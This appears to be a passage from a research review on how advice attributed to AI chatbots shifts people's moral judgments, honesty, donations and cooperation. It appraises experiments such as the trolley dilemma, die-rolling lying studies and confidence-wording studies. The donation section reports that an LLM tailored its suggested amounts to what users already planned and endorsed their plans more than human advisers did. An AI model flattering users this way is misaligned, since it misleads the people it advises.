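Krügel and colleagues describe the advice in the bridge experiment as having almost the same effect whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. But its influence was 38 percentage points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral adviser, a difference that just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.054). If the difference is real, attributing the advice to a chatbot removed almost a third of its influence. In the switch version, there was little sign of a difference (p = 0.62).

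In the first study by Landes and colleagues, the estimated difference between the sources was about 2 points on the slider. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself, so people may well discount advice from one of the sources substantially. Wolff's first study is better evidence that the sources have similar influence, since it was larger and its two estimates for deontological advice were nearly identical. To establish equality, researchers would need to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a difference that large.

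A label can also fail to make a difference because people don't notice it. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which labelling a short text about nutrition as AI-written barely changed how people rated it. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source. Missed labels are less of a concern for the bridge experiment, which excluded people who couldn't identify their adviser, and for Wolff's first study, which introduced the adviser before the dilemmas began.

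Attributing identical texts to humans and chatbots isolates the effect of the stated source, but outside the laboratory humans and chatbots write different advice, which is another reason not to generalise from these experiments. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with an incentive to persuade also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively. If something similar is true of moral advice, experiments that give both advisers the same words understate how influential chatbots are compared with people.

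### Compliance, duration and hypothetical cases

Some participants may have followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Giving opposite advice to different groups doesn't solve this problem, since each group can guess that it is supposed to agree with the advice it read. Compliance would also explain why the source matters so little, because someone trying to please a researcher has no reason to care whether the advice came from a chatbot or a philosopher.

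Compliance is unlikely to explain all of these effects. People who simply went along with the advice should also have followed Wolff's utilitarian advice, at least in the dilemmas where their judgments could still have shifted toward it. Landes and colleagues found in a later study that absurd reasons could undermine a recommendation. Participants in the investment experiments could also lose money by following bad advice. But we can't tell from these findings how much of a 10-point or 38-point effect is compliance.

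It is also unclear how long the changes last. Participants in the moral experiments typically read a few sentences about a case and answered straight afterwards. Landes and colleagues cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and that this reduction had not changed significantly two months later. This shows that an LLM can have lasting effects, but those participants had a back-and-forth exchange about a factual belief. The effect of reading a few sentences about someone else's moral dilemma might fade much sooner.

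Repeated use could strengthen or weaken a chatbot's influence on moral judgments. Users might come to rely on a chatbot that has seemed sensible before, or grow wary after noticing a mistake. Krügel and colleagues doubted that users would discover ChatGPT's inconsistency for themselves. Someone who asks a moral question once and gets a fluent answer has no reason to rephrase the question to see whether the answer changes.

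Finally, the moral dilemmas were hypothetical. Participants who decide that the seller should keep the promise to the uncle don't have to give up $100 themselves, and those who judge the bridge dilemma don't have to push anyone. People may change their answers more readily when they don't face the consequences, and they might not act on the new answer when their own money is at stake.

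## Does AI advice change what people do?

AI advice can change what people do when real money is at stake, at least when everyone is advised towards the same choice. The clearest case is advice to lie for profit. In a more recent experiment, talking freely with a chatbot before deciding how much to give to charity had no detectable effect on people's donations, although they trusted the chatbot far more than other participants trusted a human adviser. There is much less evidence about behaviour than about judgments, and hardly any of the behavioural evidence comes from ordinary life.

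### Lying for money

Researchers can rarely catch individuals lying, so they often use a method that detects lying in a group. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, and higher numbers earn more money. If everyone is honest, the reports should average about 3.5, and about one in six should be a six. If a large group reports far more sixes than that, some of its members must be lying, though nobody can tell which ones.

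Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms*, used this method with 1,817 people. Each point on the reported roll was worth 50p, up to £3 for a six, though only a random tenth of participants received this money. Before rolling, one group read no advice, and the rest read a short text that encouraged them either to report honestly or to lie. Other people had written half of these texts, and GPT-J, a small LLM from 2021, had written the other half after extra training on the human ones. Some participants were told which source their text came from, while others were told only that there was a 50% chance of either.

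These were the results for the group without advice and for those who did not know the source:

| Advice | Written by | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| Be honest | GPT-J | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| Be honest | A person | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| Lie | GPT-J | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Lie | A person | 4.59 | 38.9% |

Some people lied without any encouragement, and advice to lie made this much more common. The share of sixes gives a rough idea of how much more. If nobody who rolls a six reports a lower number, then:

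share of non-sixes reported as a six = (share reporting a six − 1/6) / (5/6)

This figure is about 5% without advice and about 19% after GPT-J's advice to lie. It excludes smaller lies, such as reporting a two as a five.

Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whoever wrote it, even though the average report without advice was about half a point too high. GPT-J's honest advice may have helped a little, since the margin of error allows for it having removed up to about half of that excess. By contrast, the self-interested advice, which was to lie, did have a detectable effect. The first study by Landes and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of altruistic and self-interested advice.

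Telling participants that an AI had written the advice made no noticeable difference. Those who knew that GPT-J had encouraged them to lie reported an average of 4.62, compared with 4.60 for those who weren't told. Disclosure could still have weakened the advice somewhat, because the margin of error is about a quarter of a point either way and the effect of the advice was about 0.6. The participants who weren't told also knew that the author might be an AI.

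GPT-J did as well as people, which is less surprising given that it had learned from their texts and that Leib and colleagues kept only advice, from either source, that independent readers had judged clear and coherent. Participants who hadn't been told the source guessed it correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

A more serious worry is that participants took the advice as a hint about what the researchers would tolerate. Someone who is advised to lie by the people paying them could reasonably conclude that lying is allowed. The sums were also small. The advice raised the average claim by about 30p, and most participants knew they would probably never receive the money. Larger sums would make lying more tempting but also make it feel more serious, so it is hard to guess how the effect would change.

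### Giving to charity

The die-rolling participants read a fixed text and couldn't reply to it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people could discuss their decision with an up-to-date chatbot. The final sample was 572 people, about 150 of whom acted as advisers. The rest entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

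One group discussed the decision in a live text chat with an LLM, ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third decided alone. The two advised groups first stated a provisional amount. The human and AI advisers received similar instructions, which explained the decision without favouring any amount. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or an LLM.

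The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times as likely if the LLM and human groups did not differ as if they did. For the LLM group and the group without advice, the ratio was only 2.4, which is weak evidence of no difference. The reported statistics for that comparison are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. So the experiment doesn't give good evidence that talking to the LLM made people less generous, but it can't rule out a fall in donations of as much as a third.

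Participants' opinions of their advisers differed far more. They rated the LLM's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the human advisers, and found it more rational and convincing. They also said its advice had changed their minds slightly more.

Myers and Everett found the reverse, probably because they compared AI advisers with human experts. The human advisers in the donation experiment were strangers taking part in the same study. They wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the LLM's 525, and were much less likely to offer facts about the charity or justify their recommendations. People trusted the LLM more than these strangers, but the strangers made little effort, so the result is only weak evidence that people place high trust in AI.

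Only 64% of participants advised by a human stranger believed they had been talking to a person, despite the researchers' assurance. Maier and colleagues repeated the main analyses on those who believed it and found the same pattern for donations and trust.

In most of the experiments on judgments, people trusted AI advisers less but were about as influenced by them. Here they trusted the AI more, but there was again no detectable difference in what they did. Trust ratings therefore seem to be a poor guide to influence.

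### When the advice pushes one way

The donation result does not necessarily contradict the die-rolling result, because the two experiments tested different things. Leib and colleagues assigned participants to receive advice with a known direction, whereas Maier and colleagues assigned them to an adviser without controlling what it recommended. If an adviser encourages one person to give more and another to give less, both can follow the advice without changing the average donation.

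The amounts that advisers suggested were also, on average, fairly close to what people gave without any advice, so following them would not have changed the average donation much. The LLM named an amount in 64% of conversations, with an average of £36.70. Human advisers named one in a third of conversations, with an average of £35.90. If someone intended to give £30 and moved a quarter of the way towards the adviser's suggestion, a suggestion of £37 would raise the donation by less than £2, which this experiment was far too small to detect. A suggestion of £97 would raise it by almost £17.

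The larger suggestion is plausible. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the same LLM directly, without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, whether they prompted it as a participant or as an adviser. They think it suggested much less in conversation because it accommodated the views of the person it was talking to. It was also more likely than the human advisers to endorse what people already planned. Testing the model without a conversation would therefore have led to quite different predictions from the advice people received.

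The obvious next experiment is to instruct the LLM to argue for a large donation in some conversations and a small one in others. The slides *AI Advice and Cooperation* describe a similar experiment using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. Players consulted a chatbot that was biased for or against cooperation. They cooperated more when the chatbot favoured cooperation and less when it opposed it, even if they knew about the bias. This fits the idea that the direction of the advice explains why the die-rolling advice worked and the donation advice didn't.

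In *Chatbot or Humanaut*, Babin and Chauhan (2026) found that AI advice could also make people more cooperative and generous, though human advice had a larger effect. Participants played three games, earning tokens worth one US cent each. The rules are in the appendix to an earlier version of the paper (2024).

- In the stag hunt, a player could take a guaranteed 50 tokens or choose to cooperate, which paid 100 tokens if the other player cooperated too and nothing otherwise.
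- In the public goods game, two players each had 100 tokens and could put some into a shared fund. The fund grew by half, and they split it equally. Each token put in therefore returned 0.75 to each player, so it cost the giver a quarter of a token and benefited the pair.
- In the dictator game, one player divided 100 tokens with another, who had no say.

Babin and Chauhan report that advice raised the probability of cooperating in the stag hunt by 14%, contributions to the shared fund by 19% and giving in the dictator game by 8%. They present these figures as results for human advice. The increase was smallest in the dictator game, which is the cleanest test of generosity because the giver cannot gain anything by giving. In the stag hunt, cooperating also earns the most money if the other player cooperates too.

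The human and AI texts were quite different, so we can't conclude that people discount generous advice because it comes from an AI. The human advice was more specific and appealed more to social norms. The AI advice mostly listed considerations, which gives people little to follow. For the stag hunt, it suggested that cautious players take the guaranteed tokens and that others consider the gamble, and said there was no definitively correct strategy. For the dictator game, it set fairness beside self-interest and left the choice to the player.

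Some players also chose which kind of advice to receive, and people who ask for a human's advice may already be more cooperative. The best comparison would use only the players who received advice from a random source and weren't told which. Any difference among them would have to come from the text of the advice, unless they guessed the source.

When players could choose, more of them wanted human advice than AI advice, and they were willing to pay more for it. A piece of advice cost five tokens, or five cents. The preference for human advice fits the earlier finding by Meincke and colleagues that people prefer humans before they have read anything. It doesn't conflict with the donors' high ratings of the LLM, which they gave after the conversation.

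### Advice as an excuse

To explain why advice to lie works when advice to be honest doesn't, Leib and colleagues suggest that people who are tempted to break a rule for money will do so if they can justify it, and that advice to lie supplies a justification. Participants in the die-rolling experiment who knew the source of their advice rated how justifiable it was to report a higher number than they had rolled. The average was 41 out of 100 among those advised to lie and 28 among those advised to be honest. Those advised to lie also thought that lying was more common and more appropriate. AI and human advice affected these ratings to a similar degree.

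The explanation is plausible, and it accounts for why advice to be honest has so little effect, since people don't need an excuse to be honest. But participants gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have lied first and then decided that lying was justifiable, as Leib and colleagues acknowledge. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to weaken the excuse and see whether people lied less.

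Participants held themselves more responsible than their adviser for the number they reported. On a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible), the average rating was nearly the same for AI advisers (28.3) and human advisers (27.0).

Other people partly accept advice as an excuse for selfishness. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) asked evaluators to judge people who had behaved selfishly or generously, with or without advice. The evaluators could also punish them, at a cost to themselves. They punished selfish behavior less when it followed selfish advice, and more when it followed generous advice, than when the person had received no advice.

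The evaluators held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, but did not punish them any differently. Here too, the source of the advice affected people's stated judgments more than their actions. If the result holds outside the laboratory, someone who behaves selfishly on a chatbot's advice can expect slightly more blame than someone who followed a friend's advice, but about the same punishment.

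### After working with the adviser

The participants in these experiments met their adviser once, for a few minutes. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months as part of a course. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Both gave the same support in simulated military operations, such as gathering intelligence and analysing threats.

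At the end, the cadets faced a wartime dilemma with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would cause about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would cause about four million. The cadets made a choice, then read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. They chose again, then read the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, and made a final choice.

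Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice after the first recommendation, on the whole towards it. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 ended up with their original choice. Almost the same proportion changed after the first recommendation whether it came from the robot (49%) or the human (48%), but with so few cadets the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction.

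The study is unusual for its long collaboration, but the cadets still made their choices on paper about imaginary deaths, so it is evidence about judgment in a realistic setting and not about conduct. No group answered three times without advice, and everyone received the recommendations in the same order. Some cadets may therefore have changed their answers because they had second thoughts or sensed that the researchers expected them to. The number who changed twice within a few minutes also suggests that the first recommendation hadn't firmly convinced many of them. Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisers present competing values side by side, because a single recommendation may not have a lasting effect.

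### Following personal advice in everyday life

The largest study of what people do after the experiment concerns personal advice in general, some of which has a moral side. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to answer questions about whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

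Among people who had discussed a personal matter with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. The rate also stayed above 60% when the recommended action was more consequential, harder to reverse or more time-consuming. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying because people did not seem to rely on the chatbot less when more was at stake. However, most of the conversations were about fairly low-stakes matters.

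The 75.6% figure needs to be read alongside the 59.5% of the control group who said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies. The difference of 16 percentage points is much less dramatic than 75.6% alone, but it doesn't measure the chatbot's influence either, because following a suggestion about a hobby is different from following one about a marriage or a job.

People might say they followed advice that made little difference for several reasons. As Luettgau and colleagues point out, they may misremember, or want to give the answer they think the researchers hope for. They may also have been advised to do something they already intended to do. Chatbots also tend to make many suggestions, and a person who followed one out of ten could probably answer yes. In this study, people were more likely to report following advice when the conversation had contained more of it, but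 this is only a correlation because the researchers did not vary the amount of advice.

A comparison between randomly assigned groups, all discussing personal matters, is more informative. Some participants talked to a version of the chatbot that had their background details and their answers to questions about the problem. Of these, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose chatbot had no such information. The difference is small and still relies on self-reports, but both groups had the same reasons to exaggerate, so it is harder to dismiss than the overall figure. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the added information made the advice more feasible and useful. Chatbots that remember months of conversations may have a larger effect.

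None of this shows how often a chatbot's advice leads people to keep or break a promise. To find out, researchers would need to observe what people do and compare those who received the advice with similar people who did not. Leib and colleagues took this approach in a die-rolling experiment with a few pounds at stake.

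## Do people weigh the reasons an AI gives, or follow its verdict?

Most of the advice in these experiments came with reasons, so people could have been influenced by the reasons, the verdict or both. The most direct way to separate the two is to remove the reasons and measure how much influence remains. For example, if advice to keep a promise moves people by 20 points with an argument about trust and by 5 points without it, the argument accounts for most of the effect. If the verdict alone also moves them by 20 points, the argument added nothing, and people seem to have deferred.

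This inference can go wrong in two ways. First, people who read a bare verdict can supply their own reasons, especially when the case makes them obvious. For example, someone advised to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people can see without being told that five deaths are worse than one. So if a bare verdict works as well as a full argument, people didn't need the AI's reasons, but they may have weighed their own. Second, an argument can add influence without anyone weighing it, if it just makes the adviser look competent.

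### Trolley advice without the argument

Krügel and colleagues ran this test on the bridge dilemma with 1,269 participants. Some read advice to push the stranger and others read advice not to. For half of the groups, the researchers cut the sentences that argued for the verdict. They also varied whether the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser, which made eight groups in all. These were the shares who approved of pushing:

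| Stated source | Reasons | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Given | 70% | 27% | 43 percentage points |
| ChatGPT | Removed | 77% | 23% | 54 percentage points |
| Moral adviser | Given | 75% | 18% | 57 percentage points |
| Moral adviser | Removed | 78% | 19% | 59 percentage points |

Removing the argument from ChatGPT's advice did not reduce the advice's influence, which rose by 11 percentage points, though chance could explain a rise of that size. The moral adviser's influence hardly changed when the argument was removed.

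Having too few participants to detect a difference is less of a concern here than it usually is when an experiment finds none. If the groups that read the same verdict were about equal in size, the margin of error on the 11-point rise is roughly 14 points either way. At the end of that range most favorable to the argument, ChatGPT's argument added about 3 points to an influence of more than 40. For the moral adviser, the rise was only 2 points, so with a similar margin of error the argument could have added about 10 points.

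It seems fairly likely that people modestly discount advice from ChatGPT, at least when the advice comes with reasons. In the table, approval did not differ significantly among the four groups advised to push, or among the four advised not to. But when the advice came with reasons, its influence was 14 points lower for ChatGPT than for the moral adviser. The 2023 bridge experiment had a 17-point gap in the same direction, and two similar gaps are less likely to be due to chance than one.

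### A way out of the dilemma

In an experiment by Krügel and colleagues, giving arguments for moral advice made no difference to whether people followed it, whether the advice came from a chatbot or a moral adviser. The researchers had thought that a chatbot's plausible arguments might be what persuades people, since it has no obvious moral authority. The result counts against that idea, and it also suggests that the explanation for why people follow the advice has little to do with chatbots.

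The published paper, *Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026), suggests that advice "might" offer people a way out of a dilemma. Both answers to the bridge dilemma are unpleasant, and advice lets people settle on one without working through the conflict. If they can find a justification afterwards, it doesn't matter much whether the adviser supplies an argument. The paper adds that chatbots did not create this problem but may make it worse, because they make advice on all sorts of questions easy to get. If this explanation is right, teaching people how chatbots work would not be enough to protect them, and they would also need to be better at moral reasoning.

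Leib and colleagues gave a similar explanation for lying about die rolls, where advice served as an excuse. But the die-rollers had an option they wanted to take, whereas people facing the bridge dilemma may just want to stop deliberating.

Krügel and colleagues reached this explanation mostly by ruling out others, and comparing the eight groups doesn't test it directly. A study could test it by asking people how torn they feel before they see any advice. If advice works as an escape, it should have the most influence on the people who feel most torn and very little on those who find the answer obvious.

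Wolff reaches a similar view from a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1986). In this theory, people who are willing and able to think hard about a message are persuaded by its arguments, while others rely on simple cues, such as whether the source seems expert. Wolff argues that moral advice mostly works as such a cue, saving people the effort of balancing principles against each other, and that a long argument can weaken the advice by making them do the thinking they were trying to avoid. But none of Wolff's four studies compared advice with and without reasons, so they give this part of Wolff's account little support.

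### Good, absent and absurd reasons

The third study by Landes and colleagues applied the test to everyday dilemmas. It followed the before-and-after design of their second study, with 663 participants in the UK. The chatbot, which the researchers called AdviceAI, first answered participants' own questions helpfully and then advised them on the laptop or used-car case. In every version the advice was to take the selfish option, but the support for it differed:

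- Good reasons: the argument for selling online from the earlier studies, which called the higher offer "a fair market opportunity".
- No reasons: a recommendation to "pursue the choice where you sell the laptop for more money", followed by a neutral restatement of the case.
- Absurd reasons: a warning that laptops "might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200", along with alien observers and fortune-telling squirrels.

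Because of the restatement, a difference in length could not explain the results. Krügel and colleagues had cut the argument without replacing it, which left a shorter text.

Before the advice, participants leaned towards the altruistic option, averaging about 25 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic). A recommendation without reasons moved them about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points towards the altruistic option, away from what the chatbot recommended.

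Participants given good reasons were more likely than those given none to say that the advice contained good reasons, that it raised considerations they hadn't thought of, and that it made them rethink their answer. They also rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy. Yet participants in all three groups were about equally likely to say they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI recommended. They also tended to reject the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer, although Landes and colleagues think the recommendation itself did influence them.

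### Does advice only have to seem good enough?

Landes and colleagues infer from these results that people follow a rule of thumb. They check whether the advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks obviously wrong. On this account, better reasons make no difference once the advice has passed this check. Landes and colleagues compare this to how people treat AI-written code, which they may skim for obvious mistakes and then run without working out whether it is correct.

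The rule explains how people can ignore the quality of an argument in one comparison and react to it in another. The escape account explains the response to the absurd reasons less well, because someone who only wanted a verdict could have taken AdviceAI's and ignored its reasons about squirrels. The two accounts are compatible if people want a way out of the dilemma but won't take one that looks ridiculous.

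However, the version without reasons still included the obvious argument for selling the laptop online, which is that it brings in another $100. The bare recommendation mentions "more money", and the restatement gives both prices. The good reasons added only some ways to spend the money, reassurance about the uncle and praise for financial good sense. Most people could have thought of these themselves. The bridge experiment has the same weakness, because the story already gives the numbers of deaths. Both studies therefore show that an argument adds little when people can already see the main reason for the verdict. A better test would use a case where the most important consideration is easy to miss, and point it out in only some versions of the advice.

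The good reasons in the third study by Landes and colleagues may also not have seemed very good to participants. The study used only selfish advice because it had produced larger changes in the second study (22 points on average, against 15 for altruistic advice). That made an effect easier to measure, but participants in the first study had rated selfish advice of this kind only about half as highly as altruistic advice. An argument about what a broken promise does to a family might have added more to a bare verdict than an argument about newer equipment.

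The study was also less precise than the bridge experiment. Going by the reported averages, the recommendation with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. The margin of error on this 3-point difference is about 4 points either way, so the good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect. The bare recommendation clearly had an effect, but the claim that good reasons add nothing rests more on the bridge experiment than on this study.

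Landes and colleagues had not predicted the backfire before collecting the data, and they advise caution about it. The "seems good enough" rule doesn't predict it either, since people who reject a piece of advice should stay where they were. Perhaps participants took the silly argument as a sign that there was no sensible case for selling. People may also become a little more altruistic when they answer the same question twice, which could explain some of the shift. The study can't rule this out, because it had no group that answered twice without advice and none that received the opposite advice. But this effect would have been the same for the group that read bare advice and the group that read absurd advice, so it can't explain why they ended up about 14 points apart.

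Hardly any real chatbot would defend its advice with fortune-telling squirrels. When a chatbot is wrong, it is likely to give an argument that reads well but doesn't hold up. The rule implies that people would accept most arguments of this kind, but Landes and colleagues did not test any, so it is unclear how bad an argument has to be before people notice.

### An experiment in which reasons seemed to help

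One experiment appears to contradict both of these studies. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people, in four groups of about 41, judge 18 dilemmas from the trolley family. One asked whether a firefighter should break a window to save five children if that would knock another person off the ledge. A control group answered without any influence. A second group first heard verdicts from what they thought was an autonomous AI system, but was actually a researcher playing recordings of a robotic voice. A third group heard the same verdicts with a sentence or two of justification, for instance that one option "preserves more lives". The fourth group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer before or after them.

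In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the AI or the actors gave answers that the researchers had chosen to violate common moral norms. Venerina and colleagues report that people conformed to the AI significantly more when it gave reasons. When it did, they conformed to it about as much as to the actors. The effect of giving reasons was large by the usual standards of psychology (0.8 standard deviations).

But the paper does not make clear what its conformity score measures. Venerina and colleagues describe it as the average distance between a participant's answers and a set of "predicted" answers derived from the control group, and say that a lower score means more conformity. The average scores were 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the actors.

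Suppose people in the control group rate pushing the stranger at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (absolutely necessary), and the AI's verdict amounts to a 5. A participant who would have said 2 hears the verdict and says 4. By conforming to the AI, this participant goes from 0 to 2 points away from the control group's answer and from 3 points to 1 point away from the AI's. If the predicted answers were the control group's own, a low score would therefore mean that the AI had little influence, and the study would have found that reasons made people conform less, the reverse of the reported result.

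Venerina and colleagues probably meant the predicted answers to be the AI's answers, which they had designed to oppose the control group's. Their interviews support this reading. Participants who heard verdicts without reasons called the AI a soulless machine or said it needed more training, while some of those who heard reasons described it as a guide.

The spoken and written answers make the score harder to interpret. Participants said each answer aloud and entered it on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. So people often agreed with the actors in public and then wrote down something else. The paper does not specify which answers went into the score. If the written ones did, the actors' low score is puzzling under the intended interpretation, because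 these participants had mostly written down their own opinions. The low score would make sense if the score measured distance from the control group.

The paper has other inconsistencies. Venerina and colleagues describe the answers as yes or no, but the questions in their appendix use the five-point scale. Average distances above 1 would also be impossible if they had scored yes/no answers as 0 and 1. They call the AI's verdicts deontological, but the example about preserving more lives is utilitarian. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence than the bridge experiment, which had nearly eight times as many participants and a measure that anyone can check.

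### When might reasons matter?

If the intended reading is right, the results still seem to conflict. The verdicts in the Moscow experiment were chosen to go against common norms, and perhaps people demand reasons only for verdicts that strike them as wrong. This would fit the "seems good enough" rule, because a shocking verdict given without a reason looks like a mistake, and a reason can show that it isn't one. One participant, who had thought an option was categorically wrong, recalled the AI adding that everyone involved had been in the same position, so saving the five could be right.

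The bridge experiment is a problem for this explanation. Most people think it is wrong to push the stranger, yet 77% of those who read ChatGPT's advice to push, without reasons, approved of pushing. Giving reasons did not make that advice more effective. The results are also a problem for Wolff's theory, which predicts that an argument should weaken advice that goes against common norms and strengthen advice that follows them. Among those advised to push, approval was 7 points lower when ChatGPT gave an argument, as Wolff would expect. But the argument against pushing did not strengthen the advice not to push, and none of these differences was significant.

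A better explanation may be that participants in Moscow heard a dozen odd verdicts in one session, whereas those in the other two studies read only one piece of advice on the case being tested. People might give one strange verdict the benefit of the doubt, but after several with no explanation, they could reasonably decide that the machine was faulty. A short justification would show that the verdicts followed some principle, even if people didn't share it.

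The robotic voice was also unfamiliar. Participants in the bridge experiment read advice under ChatGPT's name, and those in the laptop study had just received helpful answers from AdviceAI. People who heard the robotic voice had no such experience with it, so its justifications may have been their only evidence that it could reason. Some of them said that it had moral norms built into it or knew more about morality than they did. That sounds more like deferring to an expert than weighing an argument. If so, the justifications may have made people defer more, rather than leading them to weigh the reasons themselves.

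## Do confident wording and signs of authority increase deference?

In the few experiments on moral questions, neither confident wording nor evidence of incompetence had a detectable effect on how far people went along with an AI. Confident wording did make people less likely to report errors in an AI's reasoning, and evidence of incompetence made them trust an AI much less. On factual questions, however, the confidence of the wording has a large effect on deference.

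### Planted errors in moral reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of confident wording. In it, 800 US crowdworkers each saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the AI's verdict on whether the action was morally wrong. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

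The researchers took reasoning they had checked and found sound, and planted errors in most of it. They removed a step the verdict depended on (an omission), reversed an earlier claim (a contradiction), or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text (a hallucination). They also varied the tone. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely", and confident ones used "definitely" and "without doubt".

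| Wording | Share reporting an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People who read confident wording were about 10 percentage points less likely to report an error than those who read hedged wording, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Agreement and trust hardly differed between the two groups. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

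That may be slightly too strong, because the percentages in the table seem to include people who read sound reasoning. Across all three tones, participants reported an error in 15.5% of sound explanations, 39.4% of those with an omission, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with a hallucination. These four figures average about 48%, close to the table's average of 46%, whereas the three for flawed reasoning average 58%. So some of the reported errors were false alarms. A confident tone could make people less willing to report errors in any explanation, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. But Park and colleagues report that the effect was most pronounced for omissions, which is some evidence that the effect isn't just a general reluctance to report errors.

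People also reported errors because they disliked the verdict. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the usual view of the case, compared with 27% if it went against that view.

All 400 situations in the experiment came from MORALISE, a collection of pictures and texts that people had labelled as showing morally acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. But the planted errors were factual or logical, and so was the question about them. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether people notice sloppy reasoning in a moral case, but much weaker evidence about whether they notice a bad moral argument. An explanation can describe the picture correctly and never contradict itself, yet still rest on a bad moral assumption, such as that promises to relatives don't count.

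### Does confidence make people agree?

Agreement is the closest thing in this experiment to a measure of influence. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 0.08 points higher for confident wording than for hedged wording, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. That rules out a large effect but not a small one, which is what we should expect if confident wording works by hiding errors.

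Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the error rated their agreement at 4.08 on average, compared with 3.30 for those who reported one. If missing the error caused all of this 0.78-point difference, a confident tone that made 10 more people in 100 miss an error would raise average agreement by 0.1 × 0.78, or about 0.08 points. That assumption overstates the effect of missing an error, since disagreeing with a verdict also makes people look for errors. The researchers found a difference of about 0.08 points, but an experiment of this size can't distinguish it from zero.

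The effect on people who miss the error could still be substantial, but the experiment recorded no judgments before the explanation, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Confidence on factual questions

Outside morality, people respond strongly to how sure an AI sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with trivia questions in which people relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but a 92-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

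In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedging in a more realistic task. They asked 404 people to answer eight yes/no medical questions, most of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". These participants agreed with the AI less often than those who saw no hedges, and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Microsoft gives first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance for AI products, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

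The researchers attached the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no clue about which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the AI was unreliable and participants could consult other sources. Someone wondering whether to keep a promise to an uncle can't look up the answer. A hedge might lead them to think harder or ask a friend, but it might also leave them with whatever they were already inclined to do.

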